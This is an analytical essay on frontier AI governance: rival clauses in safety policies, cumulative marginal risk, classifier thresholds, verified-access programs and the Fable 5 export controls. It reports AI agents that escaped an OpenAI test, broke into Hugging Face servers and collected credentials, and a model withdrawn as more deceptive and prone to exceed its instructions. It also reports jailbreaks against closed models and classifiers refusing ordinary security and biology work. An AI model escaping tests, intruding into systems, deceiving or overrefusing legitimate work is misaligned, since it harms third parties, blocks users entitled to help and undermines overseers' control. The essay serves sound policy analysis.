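Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

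Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective February 24, 2026, removed it. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

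Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, even if a rival releases a model without such safeguards. The promise includes classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. The February change mainly affects more dangerous abilities that future models may have, such as automating the work of top research teams.

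OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has acted before it can use its clause. Anthropic removed its promise in advance, because of a situation that it acknowledged "has not yet arisen". On the other hand, Anthropic has to explain itself in more detail. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it must also publish:

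- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must also approve it. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Anthropic later gave the trust the power to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

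An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors' behavior, and these rules can strengthen safeguards. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could double the pace of AI progress, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. But people who fear being outpaced describe a careless competitor close behind, and in that situation Anthropic does not promise to delay.

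Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some call any developer's safety commitments worthless. Mowshowitz also asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" One argument in Anthropic's favor is that if it would have abandoned the promise under pressure anyway, outsiders are better off knowing in advance. But the old promise gave employees and the public something to hold the company to, and a plan that the company grades itself on is a weaker substitute.

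Later events suggest it is too strong to claim that one company cannot slow down alone. OpenAI paused work in August and again in September. In October it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another post by Mowshowitz. Anthropic, which has stated since April that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, says it has delayed its next model too. Neither company waited for a law. But these delays lasted weeks, and a developer that paused for a year could lose its position.

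### Thresholds that depend on other models

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework reserves its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Taken literally, this definition lets a model leave that level because a competitor has released something equally dangerous. Meta would not need to invoke an exception, since the model would no longer meet the definition.

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it with existing tools. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools, and a competitor's release in 2026 doesn't change that baseline.

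Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement. The same reasoning is behind Anthropic's change, but an executive's remark doesn't bind Google DeepMind to anything.

### When a safeguard stops changing outcomes

The case for these rules is that a safeguard's drawbacks are justified only if it changes the outcome. Suppose a rival publishes an open model that gives an attacker the same help as OpenAI's. An attacker blocked by OpenAI's classifier downloads the rival's model and carries out the attack anyway. The classifier's only remaining effect is to inconvenience legitimate users by mistakenly blocking some harmless requests.

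This argument is good if the substitute is about as capable and attackers know about it and are willing to switch. Some evidently don't switch, so a safeguard may still catch careless attackers even if it fails to stop determined ones. The people Anthropic banned over possible biological weapons work were using Claude although open models were available, and Anthropic could catch them because it monitored the model.

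The argument also applies only to safeguards against misuse by customers. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to catch its own models when they try to get around restrictions or attack other systems. A competitor's release of a dangerous model without protections would not make OpenAI's agents any less likely to break out of a test. Yet the clause covers the safeguards required in a whole "capability area", and the cybersecurity requirements include protections against misaligned models. Limiting the clause to safeguards against misuse would keep most of what its defenders want.

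### How small steps add up

The main objection is that risk can build up as each developer uses the previous one's release to justify its own. Company A releases a model that adds a little risk. Company B takes the risk that now exists as its baseline and adds a little more, and company C does the same after B, while each can truthfully say that its own model added little.

Suppose each release adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it, and that the risk starts at 1.

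| Release | Risk after it | Increase on the previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 1.77 | 10% | 77% |
| 7 | 1.95 | 10% | 95% |
| 8 | 2.14 | 10% | 114% |

If each release raises the risk by 10%, eight releases multiply it by 1.1⁸, or about 2.1. A rule that allowed any increase of up to 15% over the previous level would approve all eight. Increases of 5% would multiply the risk by about 1.5, and increases of 20% by about 4.3. These percentages are invented, and real risk can also fall between releases, for example when defenders repair vulnerable software. Eight releases need not take long, since Fable 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Astra and Fable 5.2 all appeared between June and November 2026.

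OpenAI's conditions would slow this decline in safeguards, because by staying more protective than its rival, OpenAI would avoid setting a lower standard for others to cite. However, a more capable model with slightly better safeguards can still be more dangerous than the rival's, so the outcome depends on what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase in overall risk.

A defender of the clause could correctly reply that if each step adds nothing, eight steps add nothing either, but it is difficult to show that a step adds nothing. If 20% of people in an experiment completed a hazardous task with existing tools and 22% completed it with the new model, the relative increase would be 10%. Researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. A much smaller experiment would probably find no significant difference,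 and could do so for all eight models in turn.

### Stopping the ratchet

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If developers measured every release in the table against the starting level and allowed an increase of at most 15%, the first would pass and the second would fail. OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline when it rates models. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. But this comparison determines only whether a model needs safeguards. The rival clause allows a more recent comparison to determine how strong they must be, which can start the ratchet. Using the 2021 baseline for both decisions would prevent this.

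A fixed baseline becomes less informative with age. By 2030, a model might far exceed the tools of 2021 and still add nothing to what everyone already has. Developers could publish comparisons with both the fixed baseline and current tools, so that readers can see a large total increase even when the recent one is small. Anthropic's duty to admit high absolute risk partly does this, but it requires only disclosure and doesn't limit the risk.

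Another option is to cap the total risk from all models together. With a cap of 1.5, the first four releases in the table would pass and the fifth would fail. This limits the risk the public cares about, but no one can estimate the total very precisely. It could also be unfair, since the fifth developer might have the best safeguards and still be refused because the first four had used up the allowance. If one of those four had published its weights, no regulator could recover its share of the allowance by withdrawing the model.

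The remaining option is to apply one rule to every developer, so that none can cite a less careful rival as a reason to loosen its safeguards. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, and for countries to align their standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for harmonized rules and for developers to act together to pace their work. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

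A common rule makes the rival clauses unnecessary only if it covers the developers most likely to trigger them. A body of three American companies with mostly closed models would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. If either published a dangerous model without lasting safeguards, OpenAI could still use its clause.

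## The argument that safeguards hinder defenders, and access for verified users

Some critics of strict safeguards point out that defending a computer system and attacking one involve many of the same requests. Someone who asks a model to explain a piece of malicious code may have written it, or may have just found it on a hospital's server, and the request can look identical in both cases. If a safeguard blocks the request, it makes the hospital less safe, because the hospital's security team goes without help while the attacker uses a jailbreak or an open model instead.

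### The refusals at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Over a weekend they collected credentials and got into several internal systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who the attacker was, describes how staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. They first tried frontier models hosted by their developers. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests.

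Staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company.

The case is good evidence that safeguards can block urgent and legitimate work, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed it, and it found a substitute that worked. The attacker was an AI system being tested inside OpenAI, not a criminal who had switched to an open model, so the restrictions on OpenAI's public products didn't affect it.

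Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than its co-founder Delangue, who called for models without restrictions. The company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Other security professionals have complained about refusals of much more ordinary requests. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 refused any request remotely related to cybersecurity, even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

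Developers can't solve this by taking users at their word. CNA reports that attackers in recent AI-assisted break-ins got help from models by claiming to do legitimate defensive work.

### Where to set a classifier

In its post on bringing Fable 5 back, Anthropic explains how it decides what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should block. Some requests are clearly harmless. Others are clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Many are ambiguous, such as looking for vulnerabilities in a program. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic blocked both the harmful and the ambiguous requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, it also blocked some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

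The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so with a wide margin the user gets an answer that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the jailbreak that led to the June export controls achieved no more than this. But a wide margin also means more refusals for honest users, and because attacks are rare, the number of wrong blocks can be surprisingly large.

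Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones, which comes to 990 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the 50,940 blocked requests are malicious, because harmless requests far outnumber malicious ones to begin with.

A developer can wrongly block fewer requests by loosening the classifier or by building a more accurate one. The table compares the two options, again with invented numbers.

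| Classifier | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocked | Malicious share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 10 | 49,950 | 50,940 | 1.9% |
| Loosened (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 100 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| More accurate (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 10 | 9,990 | 10,980 | 9.0% |

The loosened classifier blocks 39,960 fewer harmless requests than the strict one but lets through 90 more malicious ones, a ratio of 444 to 1. Loosening is probably worth it if most malicious users want help with a phishing email, but it isn't if even one of them could kill thousands of people with the answer.

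The trade-off is less stark in practice, because a user wrongly blocked on Fable 5 still gets an answer from the weaker model, and some of the 90 malicious users could have found the same help elsewhere.

The loosened classifier and the more accurate one block almost the same number of requests, but the loosened one misses ten times as many malicious requests. Anthropic's September update seems to have both loosened the safeguards and made them more accurate. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the new cybersecurity safeguards as more precise, but it attributes part of the 60% drop in interventions to a new rule that lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities. The public model still passes requests to write exploits to a weaker model.

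The invented 5% figure is probably too low for security work on Anthropic's public models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, October 2026) still describes those models' safeguards as conservative enough to "block most cyber work".

### The same problem in biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost every question about biology. The company's tests had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

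Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it after consulting experts. These changes produced the 85% reduction in biology interventions that Anthropic announced in August. They mainly help students, people trying to understand a lab result, and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

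Professional research is harder to unblock because the work is dual-use. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A better classifier can learn to allow questions about cholesterol, but if a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same information, their requests may be identical, so the developer has to find out who is asking.

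### Whether wide access favors attack or defense

Even if safeguards block many defenders, removing the safeguards makes people safer only if defenders gain more than attackers do. The companies behind the July open-weights letter claim that wide access helps defenders, and there are good reasons to think this is true in software. A company can search its own source code for flaws before it releases a program, and a single fix protects every customer who installs it, sometimes within days. OpenAI reports that it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It told Google, which issued a fix.

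Anthropic has tried this on a much larger scale in Project Glasswing, which gives its Mythos models to organizations that protect important software. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were high or critical in severity.

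A flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it, however. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far. The data come from 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the organizations sorted their findings in different ways, so the figure doesn't mean that they have fixed only 7% of the flaws. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever.

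Timing therefore matters as much as ability. Let *D* be the time defenders need to find a flaw, write a fix and install it. Let *H* be their head start before attackers get a similar model, and *A* the time attackers then need to build a working attack. Defenders finish first if *D* < *H* + *A*.

Suppose defenders need 30 days to fix a flaw and attackers need 5 to exploit it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, *H* is zero and attackers have 25 days to use the flaw. If defenders get the model 120 days early, roughly the current lag between closed and open models, they finish 95 days before the first attack. A water utility that needs 400 days to replace old equipment is exposed either way.

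People can patch software quickly, which is mainly a reason to give defenders access first and a much weaker reason to give everyone access at once. Anthropic designed Glasswing around this idea. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company wanted defenders to have time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users.

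A head start of a few months would do much less in biology. In his reply to the July letter, which Anthropic published, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. He argues that defending against such a weapon is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid vaccines. Vaccine makers had candidate designs within weeks in early 2020, but testing, manufacturing and distributing the vaccines took far longer, so a model that only speeds up design would save little time.

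Amodei presents the danger only as a possibility. One reply to him is that attackers also need time, materials and laboratory skill, so *A* may be long as well. This reply is reasonable for today's models but becomes weaker as models get better at guiding people through practical work.

A better reply is that defense can start before an attack. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, improve indoor air and watch for new pathogens, and companies that make DNA can screen their orders. Many of these measures work against a wide range of pathogens, so nobody has to wait years for a specific vaccine. But they depend mostly on money and public authority, and releasing a less restricted model to the public would do little to advance them.

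Restrictions can also slow the development of treatments. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. The targets included a protein from the Nipah virus, which causes a deadly brain infection. Keeping this ability from scientists would be a real loss, but a developer can limit access to scientists whose identity it has checked.

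Amodei seems to be right about vaccines and drugs against a particular pathogen. For software, the advantage depends on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders can install fixes.

### Access for verified users

Tiered access gives the less restricted version only to verified users, which changes whose requests its classifier screens. Suppose only 10 of 1,000,000 requests from verified users are malicious. The strict classifier from the table would then block about 5,000 harmless requests for each malicious one it stopped, so the case for loosening it is much stronger for verified users than for the public.

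Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations through Glasswing. It later acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model, and didn't know of any developer that had. A separate program reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's weaker models for approved security teams. In October Anthropic merged the two into one program with three tiers. The table is based on the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

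| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malicious code, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorized simulated attacks and writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Also authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

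Anthropic tested the tiers by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without access to the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat reports a success rate of 67.6% with no safeguards, so Red Team users lose almost nothing on these tasks.

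OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which admits users under rules called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialized security model. In August, OpenAI divided the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the server-side guardrails, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. By early September, 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using the program, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

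Daybreak Blue raised Sol's compliance rate only from 1.5% to 2.0% in OpenAI's evaluation. OpenAI says that the evaluation covers advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, getting around logins and gaining higher permissions on a system. It recommends Blue for code review, analysis of malicious code and responding to break-ins, and the low score doesn't show that Blue fails at those tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the evaluation's requests as the ones defenders usually make when they analyze code or look for vulnerabilities, which may make Blue seem almost useless.

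The evaluation shows why some researchers need the Red tier. Security researchers had complained that the previous specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, kept refusing requests. In the evaluation, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the same requests.

Both companies' tests use attack-like tasks, so they measure how well the tiers keep offensive abilities away from people who haven't qualified for them. The tests don't measure how often an approved defender's ordinary work is still blocked, which matters more to a company in Hugging Face's position. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals and blocks on work the program permits.

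Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from Mythos without being able to prompt it. In its Claude Security product, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person must approve. Partner companies are building the model into their own tools in a similar way. Since the customer can't ask for an exploit, the developer can serve many more people with less vetting. But such a tool does only what it was designed to do, and a team facing an unfamiliar break-in may need to ask questions its makers didn't foresee.

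### Who gets in, and how quickly

Small defenders are the most likely to be left out. Individuals can get Anthropic's Defense Access with a government photo ID, but they can't apply for the higher tiers. A small security-testing firm without a recognized accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work. Like every Red Team applicant, it must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. These requirements are sensible for a model that can carry out attacks, but large firms can meet them much more easily.

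Cost and expertise are further obstacles for defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reports that in an open letter on August 27, more than 100 technology and security companies asked frontier developers to provide responsible access to their models and help defenders use them, especially in critical infrastructure. A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for defenders of essential services, including water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source projects. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for open-source security and free scans of open-source projects.

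These offers answer part of the objection. Help Net Security points out that OpenAI's billion is credit for its own products, which the company wants used within six months. A utility with no security staff can't do much with credit alone, and it may face a large bill once the credit runs out. The training may be more valuable, but OpenAI hasn't said how many organizations are in the initial group getting hands-on help.

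Checks can also take too long. Two days is a long wait during a break-in, and customers who want Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program within a week of the disclosure, but Hugging Face had already analyzed the log with GLM-5.2 by then. Defenders can avoid the delay by applying before they need access, much as Hugging Face advises having a model ready, but the organizations least prepared for an attack are the least likely to have applied.

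People who favor strict safeguards worry instead that the checks will admit the wrong people. An attacker could also get the less restricted model by taking over an approved organization's account. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to limit this with stronger login requirements and monitoring, and Anthropic caps the number of users in its higher tiers. These measures probably stop most impostors, but with thousands of approved users, attackers will eventually take over some accounts.

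The hardest objection to answer is that private companies decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a rejected applicant's only recourse is to reapply to Anthropic. The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations.

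In September OpenAI announced that it would offer Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure from persistent Russian cyberattacks. A company therefore decided which government to help, though many people will agree with its choice. An independent body could set the criteria and hear appeals, which would make the decisions fairer, though probably not faster. Defenders in countries that neither the companies nor the US government trusts will still have to rely on open models such as GLM-5.2, which they can download without applying for access.

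## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what already exists

A developer that weakens its safeguards after a rival's release is claiming that the change adds little to what misusers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for checking such claims. It defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The definition also works for other releases, such as a closed model with looser safeguards.

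"Marginal" in "marginal risk" means "additional", as it does in economics, though people sometimes take it to mean "small". The marginal cost of a car is the cost of making one more, which may be high or low, and the marginal risk of a model may also be high or low. A low marginal risk doesn't mean the total risk is low. Email fraud is a huge problem, and it remains one even if a new model adds almost nothing to it.

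### The six steps

The method borrows from threat modeling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency need separate analyses.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess existing defenses, both technical ones, such as spam filters, and legal ones, such as laws against distributing abuse images.
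4. Show evidence that open models add risk, given the existing risk and defenses. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds none, and one that writes scam emails adds little if filters catch them.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. They may be able to build new defenses, sometimes with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve.

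Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in full and reached opposite conclusions. One was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older software. Open image models still made the problem worse, because users could adapt a model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise could then use the adapted version. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically withdraw them, although websites can remove the images and the adapted versions. The researchers concluded that open models added considerable risk.

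The other case was finding security flaws in software automatically. Attackers and defenders already had tools for this, and defenders could run them on their own programs first. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models this way, and they rated the marginal risk low.

That rating describes early 2024. The researchers illustrated it with ChatGPT and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each spotting a flaw in a short piece of code. Partners in Project Glasswing have since found flaws on a far larger scale, though they used a closed model, so this doesn't show that open models now add much risk. But the 2024 rating assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and nobody can take that for granted any more. The researchers listed this assumption under the sixth step, so readers can see which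 part of the analysis needs redoing.

### What seven earlier studies had shown

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven existing studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one was complete. The table shows the studies' grades on the fourth step, evidence of added risk.

| Kind of misuse | Evidence of added risk | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scam emails tailored to the recipient | None | No analysis of whether the emails would get past existing defenses |
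| Malicious software | None | No comparison with web search or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Showed that writing became cheaper, but not that the content worked or was cheaper to spread |
| Biological weapons | None | No comparison with information already online |
| Scams using a cloned voice | Partial | Little comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Showed that open models drove the growth, but made no comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
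| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | Traced most computer-generated material to open image models and described the extra burden on moderators and police |

The biology study helps explain why the debate had been so heated. It showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Some readers found this alarming, while others replied that the information was already on the internet. Both were right, but the study had not measured how much the model helped people find and use the information compared with the internet alone. Researchers have since run experiments that measure this.

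That six of the seven studies were incomplete is weak evidence about the whole field, because the researchers picked only one study for each kind of misuse and didn't require it to have compared open models with anything. They stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models increased the risk.

### A formula for added harm

The steps can be turned into a rough formula. For each kind of misuser, multiply the number of people who try, the change in their chance of success, and the harm that one success does. Then add up the results for all kinds of misuser:

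added harm = Σ *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of people who would try with or without the release, *p*₀ is their chance of success with the tools they already have (the baseline), *p*₁ is their chance with the new release, and *h* is the harm from one success. Existing defenses lower *p*₀, and any new defenses lower *p*₁.

The sum matters because people who misuse models differ so much. Suppose a model raises the success rate of 10,000 petty fraudsters by 10 percentage points, and each success costs a victim $1,000. The added harm is $1 million. Suppose it also raises the success rate of 10 skilled attackers by only 1 percentage point, but each of their successes does $1 billion of damage, which adds $100 million of harm on average. Researchers who studied only the fraudsters would find a much larger increase in success rate but miss 99% of the added harm.

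The formula also needs a term for people who try only because the tool exists. They would have had no successes otherwise, so all of theirs count as added. If there are *M* of them:

added harm = Σ [*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + *M* × *p*₁] × *h*

This version still assumes that a success does the same harm whichever tool the misuser had. If the new model also makes each success more harmful, *h* needs separate values for the baseline and the new release.

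### One release, three answers

Suppose 10,000 people attempt the same kind of attack in a year, and a developer is about to publish a new open model. The numbers are invented.

| Tool available | Successes | Successes the new open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 10 | 20 |
| A safeguarded closed model | 12 | 18 |
| Open models already released | 28 | 2 |
| The new open model | 30 | – |

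A critic who says the new model triples the number of successful attacks and a developer who says it raises the number by 7% can both be telling the truth, because they agree on every fact in the table but use different baselines.

Newcomers matter most when the baseline is already high. Suppose another 1,000 people try only because the new model is released, with the same 0.3% chance of success. They add 3 successes, so the three answers become 23, 21 and 5. The largest figure rises by 15%, while the smallest more than doubles. A developer that compares its model only with existing open models therefore has to consider how much attention the release will attract as well as how capable the model is.

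The right baseline depends on the decision. Comparing with web search shows how much AI models have raised the risk altogether, which helps decide whether an ability is dangerous enough to need safeguards. OpenAI's 2021 baseline serves the same purpose. A government planning how many attacks to prepare for needs the total, which is 30, rather than any of the three differences.

Comparing an open model with a safeguarded closed model shows the risk to society of making an ability available without safeguards. A lawmaker might use this baseline for a rule that applies to every developer. However, the rule could prevent those 18 successes only if it took effect before any comparable open model was released. In the example, such models are already out, and attackers refused by a closed model can download one. The figure is therefore most useful for the next level of ability, which no open model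 has reached yet.

The baseline of "a safeguarded closed model" also varies by model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports a test of how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. An attacker can choose the weakest of the four. The test supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 warning against assuming that a closed release is safe.

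A developer deciding whether to publish a model should compare it with the open models already available, because those will remain available whatever the developer decides. In the example, the decision changes 2 outcomes. It would change even fewer if a rival were about to publish an equally capable model, since the release would only bring those successes forward by a few months. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up in the ratchet described earlier.

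### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 this kind of comparison became central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On June 11, two days after Fable 5 came out, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, he had been speaking to them about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

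The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department then imposed the export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The government did not make its order public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials.

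Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* attributes this to Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic disputed the suspicion and said officials had never raised it with the company.

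Other reasons had little to do with the jailbreak. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report, describes an earlier quarrel over Mythos. Officials had approved 111 organizations to receive it, then learned that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Officials said Anthropic took days to name the additional recipients, but a person close to the company denied that it had withheld a partner's name. The administration wanted stronger protections on Fable 5 and a full account of who had received Mythos before lifting the controls.

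Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, which is an argument about marginal risk. It added that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. In its later post on redeploying the model, Anthropic said that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. If this is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from the abilities described in Amazon's report, because the other models stayed on sale and Kimi K2.7 could not be recalled.

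Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its post names the models but doesn't give results for each flaw. The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and appears to be the only outside expert who read the research. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and that the model did ordinary defensive work on it. She thinks every capable model can do the same. However, Anthropic gave her the paper, and she doesn't describe running the other models on the same tasks.

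Dozens of security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter. They wrote that the government had justified its action by claiming that Fable 5 gave a unique "uplift", meaning an improvement in what a user can do. They said that other models, including open ones, could produce the same results. Most of them can't have checked this against the research, since Moussouris notes that her colleagues hadn't yet read it.

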